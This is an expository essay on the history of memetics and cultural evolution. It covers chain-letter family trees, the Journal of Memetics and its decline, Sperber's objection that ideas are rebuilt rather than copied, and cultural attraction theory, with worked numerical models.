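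A single chain letter can show what a successful letter contains, but finding out how those contents got there, or whether letters without them did worse, requires comparing many versions. *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) compares 33 versions of the same letter, collected between 1980 and 1995, when photocopiers were common but email was not. A typical letter was about 2,000 characters long. The versions had 15 different titles and 23 different names for the unlucky office employee, including Carlo Dadditt, Carl Brandt and Carla Dodds. The researchers inferred that people photocopied a letter until it became illegible, and that the next recipient retyped it and introduced new errors. The Californian woman in the letter's story had supposedly retyped an illegible copy.

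To work out which letters were most closely related, they used GenCompress, a file-compression program that Xin Chen had designed for genomes. Compression programs save space by removing redundancy, such as repeated phrases. If two letters have nothing in common, compressing them together saves no more space than compressing them separately. The more text they share, the smaller the joint file. With C for compressed size, the measure for letters *x* and *y* was:

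relatedness = (C(*x*) + C(*y*) − C(*x* and *y* together)) / C(*x* and *y* together)

Suppose two letters compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,250 bytes together. Their relatedness is then (2,000 − 1,250) / 1,250, or 60 per cent. Identical letters score 100 per cent and unrelated ones score zero. A second program built a family tree from the scores for every pair.

Letters that shared a peculiarity nearly always ended up on the same branch, as expected if the peculiarity had arisen once and people had then copied it. One exception, a letter labelled L28, combined details from two distant branches, and Bennett and his colleagues concluded that somebody had written it with two different letters to hand. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that human traditions normally keep borrowing from one another in this way, whereas species stay apart once they have separated.

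*Phylogenetics of chain letters? (2019)*, a post on a blog about evolutionary trees, challenges the result. Biologists build family trees from shared changes, because features that everyone inherited from the first ancestor don't show who is closely related to whom. Compression counts both kinds of resemblance. When the blogger displayed the same scores as a network, which does not force them into a tree, they formed a tangle with a few clear groups. The exact tree, and so the order of copying, is therefore doubtful. People must still have copied the letters, because they would not have made up the name Carlo Dadditt independently.

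The errors also show how people copied. Unfamiliar names changed the most, and Bennett and colleagues explain that a typist who misreads a name cannot notice the mistake from its meaning. In the older letters, a General Welch "lost his life" and some money arrived "before his death". In the later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife" and the money arrived "before her death". Similar paired changes occur in genes, where a second mutation makes up for the damage done by the first. A simpler explanation for the letters is that somebody misread "life" as "wife" and then corrected the rest of the sentence to make sense. If so, the typists' understanding helped keep the meaningful parts of the letter stable, and pure copying is needed to explain only the parts that meant nothing to them.

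### The postscript that took over

A family tree shows inheritance, but selection also requires some versions to produce more copies because of how they differ. The best evidence for this comes from the mathematician Daniel W. VanArsdale (1998), who has gathered more than 900 dated chain letters in an online archive. In 1979 somebody added a postscript ending in "It Works" to one letter. VanArsdale found that within a few years the descendants of that single letter had replaced all the millions of similar letters without the postscript. The letter in *Nature* is one of these descendants, with "it works" just above St Jude's name at the end.

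VanArsdale found the same pattern repeatedly. In the 1970s, for instance, a letter about a lottery winner reached the United States from South America. Somebody put it on one page with an American chain letter, and the combination soon dominated.

These letters come close to passing the test that a meme must spread without benefiting its hosts or promoters. Their instructions were to send no money, so nobody collected any, and each recipient who complied had to make and mail 20 copies. Some people may have gained a little, since luck letters often carried a list of previous senders, and VanArsdale notes that people sometimes passed one on to show that somebody important had sent it to them. But this doesn't explain why letters with the postscript spread more than letters without it.

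It is harder to be sure that the postscript caused the winning letter to replace the others. Chance alone is unlikely to have replaced millions of letters in a few years, but the winning letter may have had some other advantage, such as a tidier layout or an early recipient with free use of a photocopier and a long address list. Circulating matched letters with and without the postscript would have tested this.

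### Replicating text on Usenet

Pocklington and Best looked for memes in Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups older than the web. In their 1997 paper, *Cultural Evolution and Units of Selection in Replicating Text*, they argued that an evolutionary account of culture must first identify what selection acts on. A single word is too small to be informative because it turns up everywhere, and a whole message is too large because hardly anyone repeats it intact. In his master's thesis, *Population Genetics and Cultural History*, Pocklington proposed using the largest unit that people replicate reliably.

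They used a statistical technique designed for searching documents to look for sets of words that kept occurring together. A set counted if it recurred from message to message recognisably but with some variation. Usenet suited this because a reply normally quoted the message it answered, so each reply had an identifiable parent. Replies resembled their parents more than they resembled messages in general, as Lewontin's condition of inheritance requires.

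Some of this resemblance came from the software, which inserted the old text automatically, and some from what people then wrote. The second part is ambiguous, because two people arguing about taxes will both use the words "income", "rate" and "government", whether or not either has copied the other's phrasing. Finding a unit also didn't show whether some units drew more replies because of their content. Best later studied that question separately.

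Both projects used written text, where fidelity is easy to measure. Old versions survive, and shared meaningless details, such as a misspelt name, reveal common descent. Machines also did much of the copying.

But this limited what the studies could show about ideas. Aunger accepts that chain letters, photocopies and faxes do replicate, and notes that the person at the photocopier need not even read the page. He finds it ironic that the clearest cases of replication in culture involve ink on paper, when memetics was meant to explain what people believe. His remark fits the photocopying better than the rest of the chain, because somebody still had to be worried or amused enough by the message to put the copy in an envelope.

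### The journal and its three challenges

The online *Journal of Memetics* was launched in 1997. Its *Announcement and CFP* lists Dawkins, Dennett and Hull as advisers and a first issue of four papers and a book review. At the Cambridge conference, Hull urged the field to "Stop talking about Memetics and start doing it." By Chvaja's count, the journal published 41 original studies and four commemorative ones before it closed in 2005, or about five a year.

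Bruce Edmonds, an editor of the journal and its publisher, described himself as agnostic about memetics. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), he warned that academics would soon ignore it unless it produced results, and proposed three tasks.

He first asked for one conclusive case study, and suggested nursery rhymes or the legal phrases that lawyers reuse word for word because courts have already accepted them. The study would have to identify a physical copying mechanism with a low error rate, and lines of descent long enough for adaptation to occur. It would have to demonstrate, and not just tell a plausible story, that successful versions succeeded because of identifiable advantages. Its numbers would also have to agree with population genetics, for example with a theorem that George Price published in 1970.

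Price's theorem is useful here because it separates selection from other kinds of change. Let *z* be 1 for a chain letter that has a certain postscript and 0 for one that hasn't, and let *w* be the number of copies that a letter gives rise to. The change in the postscript's share from one round to the next is:

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average of *w*, Δ*z* is the average difference between a letter and its copies, and E means the average over all letters. The first term measures selection, and is positive when letters with the postscript get more copies. The second measures changes to the text during copying. In an invented example, half the letters have the postscript and yield 1.2 copies each, and the other half yield 0.8. The first term is then 0.1, and with perfect copying the postscript's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If one copyist in ten leaves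 the postscript out, the second term is −0.06, and the share rises only to 54 per cent. A phrase can also become common through the second term alone, if people keep adding it on their own initiative, as might have happened with "For the sake of auld lang syne".

The chain letters meet much of this first challenge. Photocopiers and typists provide the mechanism, VanArsdale estimates over four thousand generations of copying, and the postscript is at least a good candidate for an identifiable advantage. But *w* is missing. Nobody knows how many copies each kind of letter produced, because collectors only have the letters that reached them.

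Edmonds's second challenge was to produce a theory of when it helps to think in terms of memes. He might tell somebody that the 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester, but the fact won't spread far by word of mouth, because people who need to be sure will check the timetable. It is common knowledge because it is true and useful, and people keep returning to the source. A nursery rhyme may be different if almost any rhythmic words would soothe a child and the ones that survive are the easiest to remember. Edmonds wanted a theory that could predict which cases were like the rhyme, using information researchers could obtain. Millikan and Dennett had disagreed on this question, and Edmonds admitted that he didn't know what the answer would look like.

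The third challenge was to build a computer simulation in which believable individuals, pursuing their own interests, began to imitate, and the things they imitated then began to evolve. The imitation could not be programmed in from the start. Edmonds compared the task to showing how life could emerge from chemicals.

### The closing of the journal

Three years later the journal closed for lack of good submissions, and Edmonds wrote a retrospective in the last issue. The blog post *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About? (2015)* quotes the retrospective at length. Edmonds distinguished a broad approach, which models communication and other social processes as evolving, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes. He wrote that the narrow approach had failed, while the broad one continued in other journals, usually without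 the word "meme". He complained that memeticists had mostly redescribed familiar things in new terms and had tried to explain religion or consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models for anything simpler.

Edmonds also included a graph in which the number of academic papers mentioning memetics seemed to peak in 2001 and then fall steeply. Tyler repeated the search in November 2008 and found that the number had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He explained that Google Scholar had not yet indexed many of the latest papers when Edmonds did his search.

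Tyler seems to be right about the graph, which was a poor basis for calling memetics a fad. But a paper that mentions memetics may be attacking it or using the word in passing, so a rising count does not show that the field was producing results. The shortage of good submissions to the field's own journal is better evidence, and Tyler's search does not affect that evidence.

### Competing explanations of the failure

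Five years before the journal closed, Aunger had identified a basic difficulty. Memeticists wanted to explain why people in a group think and behave alike, but people can become alike without copying one another. They may share genes that lead them to respond to a situation in the same way, or each may have learned the same thing from experience. Aunger argued that memeticists had to rule out both before claiming that a meme had spread.

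In the same book, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson gave reasons to doubt that either alternative could account for culture as a whole. Human knowledge accumulates too quickly for genetic change to explain it, and groups in the same surroundings have different customs. Aunger replied that neighbouring groups don't really share their surroundings, since each has inherited its own tools and buildings and may learn from those. He concluded that settling the matter would require identifying a mechanism that passes information unchanged from one mind to another. The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that communication usually works that way.

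Hull thought this was asking too much, because geneticists had done good work for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. Aunger answered that genes were already an established means of inheritance, so anyone proposing a new one had to show that there was something left for it to explain. This is fair for a farming method or a belief about the weather, which people might well work out for themselves, but less convincing for arbitrary details. No gene or private experience will lead two children to the same nonsense words in a nursery rhyme, so one must have got them from the other or both from a common source, whatever happened in their brains.

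Memeticists also never agreed on what a meme was. Chvaja sorts them into those who put memes inside the head and those who put them outside it, and finds disagreement within both camps. One writer identified memes with meanings stored in the connections between brain cells, and Aunger later identified them with the cells' tendency to fire. Others counted pots, knives and written words as memes. Aaron Lynch invented the word "mnemon" for an item of memory. He held that a person who remembers an earthquake from feeling it has a mnemon but no meme, while someone who heard about it on the news has a meme. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch doubted that memes existed as separate units. According to Times Higher Education's *Plenty of profile but a dearth of results*, he asked how many separate bits a farmer's knowledge of the weather contains, and argued that any answer would be arbitrary.

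Blackmore replies that it was mostly the critics who worried about units. She argues that memeticists can count anything people copy as a meme, whatever its size, so the opening four notes of Beethoven's Fifth and a recording of the whole symphony both qualify. She has a point, and the chain-letter research worked well without a general definition. But Chvaja's examples come from memeticists, who evidently put a lot of effort into the question. Blackmore's definition also doesn't solve the problem Bloch raised, since it can't be applied to the farmer until someone has worked out what he copied.

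Chvaja's own explanation depends on a comparison with gene-culture theory, which studies how genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other. Boyd and Richerson published an early model in 1976, the same year as *The Selfish Gene*. Their theory did not require units or exact copies. For example, a custom can persist for generations if each child adopts a rough average of what several adults do, without copying any one of them. The theory's supporters could therefore leave aside the nature of cultural units and ask when it is advantageous to learn from others, and from whom.

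Because they assumed that culture usually helps people survive, they could also predict where particular customs and genes would be found. Most people lose the ability to digest milk in early childhood. If dairying made keeping that ability an advantage, the gene responsible should be most common in regions that took up cattle farming early, and it is. In laboratory experiments that Chvaja describes, people copied whoever was most successful, and when everyone was equally successful they copied the majority. Memeticists, by contrast, stressed that customs could spread whether or not they helped anyone. They could predict little from this general claim except that a custom's spread would be unrelated to local conditions.

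He traces the difference to the origins of the two theories. Dawkins generalised to the replicator from genes, which biologists already understood, but memeticists started from the general idea and then looked for something in culture that fitted it. They had also inherited Dawkins's conviction that evolution needs replicators, so they couldn't easily set the search aside and do other work.

This account is persuasive about how memeticists spent their time, but comparing two theories can't show which of their many differences mattered. Gene-culture theorists trained students who carried on their work, whereas memeticists were often loners who published popular books without expert review. Chvaja mentions the popular books himself. He also measures success by how many scientists work with a theory, and says this doesn't show which theory is closer to the truth. The text studies suggest another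 reason for the decline of memetics. It did best with chain letters, whose usefulness explains almost nothing about their spread, but most of what social scientists want to explain is at least partly useful to somebody.

Blackmore has continued to defend memetics, though with some doubts. In 2019, after a meeting of her discussion group, she asked on her website whether memetics was any different from the rest of cultural evolution theory, and said that if not, she might as well give it up. In a 2024 article she argued that it is different, because gene-culture theorists still regard genes as the ultimate beneficiaries of culture, while memeticists hold that memes evolve for their own benefit. She cites birth control as a practice that spreads directly against the interests of genes. Chvaja points out that gene-culture theorists accept that such practices exist, and object only to making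 them the centre of the theory without enough evidence. People who use birth control also usually have their own reasons for wanting fewer children, so its spread may show only that what people want differs from what benefits their genes.

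## The objection that ideas are rebuilt, not copied (1996–2008)

Memeticists argued over what a meme was, but they assumed that people copy memes. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber thought this assumption was mistaken. In *An Epidemiology of Representations*, he wrote that communication is "not a xerox machine copying contents from one mind to another". In his view, people build their own ideas from what they already know and the clues they get from one another. If he is right, two people can share an idea that neither copied, and a custom can last for centuries without anyone copying it accurately.

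### What makes something a copy

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, Sperber (2000) set three conditions for calling B a replica of A: A must be among the causes of B, B must resemble A in the relevant respects, and the information that makes B resemble A must come from A. *Daniel Dennett* (2013), a post on a site about memetics, quotes these conditions and calls them reasonable, but complains that Sperber doesn't say which respects are relevant.

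Contagious laughter shows why Sperber needed the condition about information. When one person's laugh sets off another's, the two laughs sound much alike. But the second person already knew how to laugh and would have made much the same noise whoever had set them off. Laughter can spread through a whole room this way without anyone learning how to laugh from anyone else. Blackmore had excluded contagious yawning from memetics for the same reason, but Sperber thought that much of what she included works the same way.

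Two machines can illustrate the difference. One records a song and plays it back, while the other recognises the song from its opening bars and plays a recording it already holds. A listener might not be able to tell them apart. But if somebody changed a note halfway through the song, the first machine would repeat the wrong note and the second would play the right one.

In *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, Tyler discusses a related case in which someone laughs to mark the end of a joke and a listener later retells the joke with a laugh of their own. He replies that the listener copied the idea of laughing at that point, not the exact sound. He adds that DNA does not pass on hairstyles either, and nobody thinks this refutes genetics. He may be right about the joke if the listener would not have laughed there otherwise, but someone who merely catches a fit of giggles has not copied even the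 idea of laughing at a particular point.

Memeticists often reasoned that if a custom stays the same for generations, people must be copying it accurately. Sperber objected that this assumes what needs explaining. Children, for example, hear words in many different contexts, sometimes used literally and sometimes not, yet they end up with similar meanings. He concluded that what children hear triggers knowledge they already have more than it supplies new knowledge. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, answered that innate knowledge cannot explain how one ancestral language became Hindi in one place and Spanish in another. Both can be right, because they are talking about different features of a word. Children may well be predisposed to have a word for dogs, but they have to learn from other speakers whether it is "dog" or "perro".

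### The drawing and the paper boat

In his foreword to *The Meme Machine*, Dawkins had tried to answer doubts about how accurately people copy. He imagined a line of children in which the first copies a picture of a Chinese junk, the second copies the first child's drawing, and so on. He expected the drawings to drift until the last looked little like the original.

Henry Balfour, curator of the Pitt Rivers Museum in Oxford, had already tried something very similar in 1893. He traced a drawing of a snail crawling over a twig and asked someone to copy it as accurately as possible. Each later person copied the previous person's drawing without seeing any of the earlier ones. Laurel Waycott, who describes the experiment on a blog about the history of ideas, calls the result bizarre and nearly unrecognisable.

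Dawkins then imagined the children learning to fold a paper junk, a type of sailing boat, each by watching the one before. Some lines of children would fail because somebody forgot a step, but in many he expected the last boat to be as good as the first. If one child folds a corner slightly off centre, the next does not copy the mistake, because she can see that the corner should go to the middle. Dawkins concluded that the children were copying the instructions for making the boat, and that these instructions can survive a good deal of clumsy folding.

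Sperber accepted that the boats would survive but denied that this was copying. A child cannot see an instruction, only hands moving and paper bending, so she has to work out what the other child is trying to do. She can do this because she already understands that people have goals, and that someone who folds a corner almost to the middle was probably aiming for the middle. The boats come out well because she ignores part of what she saw and adds something of her own. Sperber therefore took the accuracy that impressed Dawkins as a sign that the children were doing something other than copying.

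He made the same point with drawings. People copy a meaningless scribble badly, and copies of the copies are worse. They copy a five-pointed star much better, and if the original is a bit lopsided, some of the copies may be better stars than the original. Each person recognises a star and draws one in the usual way.

In *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, Scott-Phillips (2017) carried out one of Sperber's thought experiments and concluded that people normally reconstruct what they pass on rather than replicate it. If so, a theory of culture has to explain which customs are easy to produce again, and why, rather than how people manage to copy them so accurately.

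### Recognising and copying

Blackmore answers by distinguishing between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. Someone who tastes a soup and tries to make it at home copies the product, while someone who gets the recipe copies the instructions. She counts folding instructions passed from child to child as inherited, however much each child has to understand to follow them.

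She has a good case about the order of the folds. Hardly any child would invent the paper junk alone, and if a teacher added a pointless extra fold, children would probably pass it on, just as they copied pointless actions in the experiments with boxes. But each child supplies the straightness of the folds. Sperber's condition about where the information comes from can therefore hold for one feature of a boat but not another.

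Dennett and McKay (2006), in *From Typo to Thinko*, went further and argued that accurate copying depends on people supplying something of their own. They imagine that Tommy writes "SePERaTE" on a blackboard and Billy copies it as "seperate". Billy ignores the capitals and writes the letters in his own usual way, much as Sperber's volunteers would draw their usual stars, but he keeps the spelling mistake. Molly, who can spell, writes "separate".

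An alphabet helps Billy because it gives him a small set of forms to choose from. He needs Tommy's writing only to find out which letter comes next, and he can do that even if the letter is badly drawn. There are about 209 billion ways to fill eight places from an alphabet of 26, and Billy wrote the same sequence as Tommy. Billy's habits explain how each letter looks, but he got the order from Tommy. In contagious laughter, by contrast, the first person determines almost nothing except whether the second one laughs.

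Dennett and McKay add that cells copy DNA in the same way. The machinery in a cell matches each unit to one of four types and makes a new unit of that type, without reproducing any peculiarities of the original. If using a ready-made repertoire ruled out copying, cells would not copy genes either. This seems to defeat any version of Sperber's objection that treats triggering and copying as mutually exclusive. In *Comment on Grabarczyk* (2019), Dennett applied the same reasoning to speech. Speakers correct what they hear to the standard sounds of their language, so the pronunciation of words changes only slowly.

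The comparison with DNA gets weaker as people draw on more knowledge to make their corrections. A cell can correct the equivalent of a typing error, but not an error that takes understanding to notice. Sally, another of Dennett and McKay's characters, turns "separate butt equal" into "separate but equal" because she knows the phrase. A cook who reads that beaten egg yolks will form stiff white cones changes "yolks" to "whites". Dennett and McKay regard this use of understanding as the main difference between culture and DNA, though they still call both replication. But the cook gets the right word by knowing about eggs, so a hundred cooks reading differently garbled recipes would all write "whites", which would remove the differences that selection needs.

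*The Memetic Mind, Not* (2013) makes a related complaint about the biology. Adding the right unit to a strand of DNA is replication, but making a protein that fights infection is part of building and running a body. The post would therefore count letters, and perhaps spelling, as matters for memetics, but not people's understanding of phrases and recipes.

### Mistakes at every step

Sperber had made a simpler objection in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. A gene might mutate once in a million replications, so selection has time to build on even a slight advantage. People change a story nearly every time they tell it, so an advantage may vanish before selection can act on it. This objection is about how much ideas change as they spread, whereas the later one is about where their similarity comes from. A whispered message may change at every step, even though whatever is left of the original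 was passed from person to person. Laughter hardly changes from one person to the next, although people learn almost nothing about how to laugh from each other.

Some memeticists later adopted the standard behind this complaint. In 1998 John Wilkins adapted Williams's definition of a gene to require that a meme's advantage or disadvantage exceed its own tendency to change. In 2000 Hull quoted this definition with approval and hoped to build a science on it, although Sperber's case against such a science had rested on much the same standard. Gil-White thought Hull and Sperber were both wrong to accept it.

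He asks us to imagine that Bob has the best serve in tennis and that everyone tries to imitate it. If they all did something random instead, Bob's serve would have no influence. If they all copied him perfectly, everyone would serve like Bob and nobody would improve. If everyone gets it slightly wrong in their own way, the average serve is still close to Bob's, and a few are better by accident. People then start imitating the best of those, and their attempts scatter around that one, so serves keep improving even though hardly anyone copies one exactly.

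This can work even if most errors go in the same direction. If Bob's way of serving feels unnatural, the average attempt will be worse than his, but an occasional better one can still become the new model. Improvement stops only when the bias is so strong that practically nobody beats the original. The example is invented, but Gil-White cites tennis racquets, and technology generally, as real cases of gradual improvement.

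Boyd and Richerson had already argued, in a 1985 book and in *Darwinizing Culture*, that cumulative adaptation does not need exact replicators. So critics cannot dismiss every Darwinian theory of culture by showing that people copy badly, and memeticists cannot infer from the fact that culture evolves that it is made of replicators. Blackmore makes that inference in *Memetics does provide a useful way*, arguing that ideas must be replicators because people copy them from one another, the ideas vary, and people select among them. Gil-White complains that this changes the meaning of "replicator". Dawkins first asked whether people copy memes faithfully enough for them to evolve, but his followers came to call anything that evolves a replicator. The dispute is partly about words, since a loose enough sense of "copy" would make Bob's serve a replicator too.

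Gil-White also denies that a meme's success must be due to its own features. If Bob wears leather trousers, his admirers may buy some, and once most of a school class is wearing them, the rest may follow to avoid standing out. The trousers spread because of who wore them and how many people did, and almost any other garment could have spread the same way.

### Inaccurate learners, accurate populations

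In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) used mathematical models to argue against Sperber. They granted that people make many mistakes when they learn from others and that their minds bias what they learn towards certain forms, but showed that selection could still shape culture.

In one of their models, people hold either of two beliefs, and a learner misjudges what another person believes one time in five. If each learner relied on a single person, a belief that everyone held would lose most of its lead within a few rounds. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common, a learner surrounded by people who all share one belief will misread about two of the ten but still see a clear majority. Only about one learner in fifty adopts the wrong belief, so the population preserves the shared belief far more accurately than individuals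 judge each other's beliefs.

Another model deals with skills such as making arrows. Everybody tries to copy the best arrow-maker, but nobody does so exactly, and most do worse. The average can still rise from one round to the next if there are enough learners, or if their attempts vary enough, because somebody will probably do better than the expert by luck. If the typical copy falls short by four times the measure of how much attempts vary, improvement takes more than about 30 learners. At seven times, it takes more than 600. Henrich used this reasoning to explain why people in Tasmania lost technologies after a sudden fall in population.

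The arrow model assumes that learners can tell who is best, which is easier to judge for arrows than for doctrines. Most of Dawkins's examples came from religion, and Henrich and Boyd themselves do not expect this kind of improvement in some religious beliefs, where they think learners' errors may be large and similar.

Both models answer the complaint about frequent mistakes, but neither covers ideas that come mostly from the learner's own mind. To cover these, Henrich and Boyd imagine that people's ideas about the moon range from a being with moods to a big rock. Mixtures are hard to think about, so learners shift whatever they pick up towards the nearer extreme. They also pay slightly more attention to people at one end of the range. Before long nearly everyone is at one extreme or the other, and the slight preference then decides which of the two takes over, though in a small population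 chance can override it. The strong pull towards the extremes has turned a continuous range of ideas into two distinct types, and selection acts on them as it would on two versions of a gene.

In effect, this is Dennett's alphabet with only two letters. Learners supply the forms, and the people they learn from determine which one they end up with. This requires at least two forms. If everyone's mind pulls towards the same one, they will all end up with it whatever they heard, and there will be no variation for selection to act on.

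Sperber later softened his position. In *Defining and explaining culture*, Claidière and Sperber (2008) argued that much of the disagreement with Richerson and Boyd was only apparent, and Sperber accepted much of the blame for the misunderstanding. The two sides still disagreed about how much of culture this pull explains, and Sperber and his colleagues built their own theory on it.

### Where people do copy

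Sperber said memeticists had to show that elements of culture inherit "all or nearly all their relevant properties" from the elements they replicate. Tyler calls this an attack on a straw man. Gil-White finds the test lopsided, because Sperber required copying to play an overwhelming part in culture but required inborn dispositions to play only some part. They are right that a Darwinian theory of culture doesn't require that much inheritance. But a general theory of memes can't accept much less if it is to explain ideas by their own advantage, because the features that make an idea catch on must then come from earlier versions of the idea. If each new host's mind supplies those features, the explanation lies in how minds work.

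Sperber acknowledged that people sometimes copy, and remarked that learning to tap dance involves more copying than learning to walk. Copying is clearest where understanding helps least, as when worshippers memorize a prayer in a language they don't speak or a scribe transcribes a page letter by letter. If someone changes a word in such a text, later copies can repeat the change, as they did with garbled names in chain letters.

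Even so, people partly rebuild written words. Nautilus' *What Misspellings Reveal About Cultural Evolution* says that most misspellings are systematic and depend on things like how often the writer has met similar words. It gives the example of people turning an unfamiliar surname into "Milton". Many people could make that mistake independently, so finding it in two documents is weak evidence that one writer copied the other. A name as odd as "Carlo Dadditt" is much better evidence of copying.

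## Cultural attraction: stability without faithful copying (1996 to now)

In *Explaining Culture*, Sperber outlined his own theory of why customs last. He accepted that people change nearly everything they pass on. But if most of them change it in the same direction, their versions will keep clustering around certain forms, and those forms can last for centuries even though hardly anyone copies them faithfully. Sperber called these forms attractors, and his followers call the theory cultural attraction theory.

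In a talk published by Edge, the psychologist Hugo Mercier imagines a storyteller who says that Little Red Riding Hood comes out of the wolf's belly but forgets to mention her grandmother. A listener who retells the story will probably restore the grandmother, perhaps without noticing that she was missing, so the mistake disappears even though nobody checked an earlier version.

Sperber used the same tale in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) to separate attraction from selection. A version that stops when the wolf eats the girl would be easier to remember, but Sperber guessed that someone who had heard only that version would either not retell it or add a happy ending. Not retelling it is selection, because the grim version then has fewer successors, while adding a happy ending is attraction, because the listener passes on something different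 from what they heard.

In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (2016), the cognitive anthropologist Olivier Morin describes a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than its original. If someone keeps copying the copies, they eventually come out completely black, and from then on every copy is perfect. A visitor who walked in at that point would think the machine worked. Morin thinks we make the same mistake when we see people pass on a tradition unchanged and conclude that they must be good at copying. They may be good at passing on that tradition only because it already suits the way they think.

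### A model with two forms

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a story has two versions, A with a happy ending and B without one. In each round, new listeners hear one version each and then retell it. Listeners who hear A retell it as A with probability 0.9. Those who hear B add the happy ending, and so produce A, with probability 0.4. If *a* is A's share of the tellings in one round, its share in the next is:

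0.9*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.5*a*

If everyone starts with B, A's share rises to 40 per cent, then 60, then 70, and eventually settles at 80. If everyone starts with A, its share falls to 80 per cent too. At that level, out of every 100 listeners, 8 drop the happy ending and 8 others add it, so A's share stays the same.

This stability comes from people repeatedly restoring the happy ending, not from faithful copying. The probability that ten retellings in a row all preserve A is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so roughly two out of three such lines lose the happy ending at least once.

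The difference between the two probabilities, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, measures how much it matters which version a listener heard. It would be 1 if everyone copied perfectly and 0 if people told the story their own way regardless of what they had heard, much as people who catch the giggles laugh in their own way. At 0.5, the first teller's influence halves with every retelling. After ten retellings, the first teller's version changes the probability of hearing A by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

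The happy ending would also have an 80 per cent share if every listener used it with probability 0.8 regardless of what they had heard. Somebody who knew only that four in five tellers had used it for a hundred years could not tell whether anyone had copied it. They would have to compare what each person heard with what that person then said.

### The dispute with Henrich and Boyd

In Henrich and Boyd's model of beliefs about the moon, a weak preference for learning from some people over others determined which belief took over. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, called this conclusion surprising and attributed it to the model's assumption that attraction is deterministic. Sperber had always meant attraction to be probabilistic, and he and Claidière argued that when it is, attraction and selection both affect the outcome.

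In the two-form example, suppose people now pass B on twice as often as A, perhaps because it is shorter. The share of listeners who hear A is then *a* / (*a* + 2(1 − *a*)), and A settles at about 63 per cent instead of 80. At that point, only 46 per cent of listeners hear A because B is retold more often, but enough listeners add the happy ending to bring A's share back up to 63 per cent. In terms of Price's theorem, selection lowers A's share by 17 percentage points in every round, and people's changes to the story restore it.

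Henrich and Boyd's learners never crossed from one extreme to the other, so the probabilities would be 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. B would then take over completely, however slight its advantage. In *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (2018), Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz object that this turns attractors into black holes, from which nothing ever escapes.

They are right that people do sometimes cross over, but the outcome depends on how often. If only one listener in a hundred switched in either direction, and people still passed B on twice as often, A would settle at about 2 per cent. The outcome would depend almost entirely on selection, as Henrich and Boyd found. Their own example of farm contracts in Illinois may be such a case. Farmers and landowners nearly always split the crop equally or give the landowner two shares to the farmer's one, presumably because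 whole numbers are easy to think about and remember. Most communities stick to one of the two, even where the quality of the land varies a lot. People's liking for simple ratios may explain why nobody agrees on 1.38 to 3.13, but it can't explain why communities differ in which simple ratio they use.

### Selection as a special case

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, tried to fit copying, selection and attraction into one scheme. They start with any population of items whose numbers change over time, such as the words or recipes used in a country. The population is "evolutionary" if its numbers at one time depend largely on its numbers at earlier times. An evolutionary population is also "selectional" if it meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and a selectional population is also "replicative" if offspring resemble their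 parents through copying.

Memeticists thought culture was replicative. Boyd and Richerson's models needed only selection. Claidière and colleagues credit that work with substantial progress but argue that much of culture is evolutionary without being selectional. In the first version of the two-form example, for instance, A's share in each round depends on its share in the previous round, but there is no selection between the forms because people retell both equally often.

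Claidière and colleagues put all these cases in one model by using a table of "impacts". Each entry is the average number of items of one type that one item of the same or another type produces in the next round. One example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and could pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In their made-up figures, each use of either pronunciation leads to 5 further uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to 4 uses of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if only one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at first, that pronunciation settles at 86 per cent of uses within 40 rounds.

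In this example, each "dar-ta" leads to 9 new utterances in all and each "day-ta" to about 5, so selection favours "dar-ta". "Dar-ta" still loses because so many of the people who hear it say "day-ta" instead. A pronunciation can therefore be more common even though it prompts less repetition.

If items produce almost only their own type, the table describes ordinary natural selection, and the type that produces the most copies of itself takes over. Claidière and colleagues therefore call selection a special case of attraction.

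The same kind of table can represent ideas in people's heads and their public expression as two separate types. Suppose everyone who remembers a folktale tells it to six listeners, and people need to hear it five times on average before they remember it properly. Each memory then leads to 6 hearings, and each hearing to 0.2 of a new memory. Memories produce new memories only through hearings, so multiplying the two numbers gives a reproduction number of 1.2 per cycle, and the tale spreads. The calculation doesn't require deciding whether the "real" meme is the memory or the telling, a question that had troubled Dawkins and his successors.

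### What draws people to the same form

An attractor, in Sperber's sense, is only a pattern in how people change what they pass on. It "does not physically 'attract' anything", he wrote in a passage quoted in *What are cultural attractors?*. Scott-Phillips and colleagues compare it to life expectancy, a statistic that summarises many deaths but does not cause them. To explain why an attractor exists, researchers have to find what causes people to make similar changes. Attraction theorists call these causes "factors of attraction" and divide them into psychological factors, in people's minds, and ecological factors, in their surroundings.

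A child learning the word "red" hears people use it for many different shades. According to Claidière and colleagues, she settles on a certain red that human colour vision makes stand out, rather than on the first shade she heard called red or the average of them all. Since other children's eyes work the same way, they end up with much the same meaning. People disagree more about "crimson" and "indigo" because colour vision helps less with them, although indigo-dyed cloth can keep the meaning of "indigo" steady where it is common.

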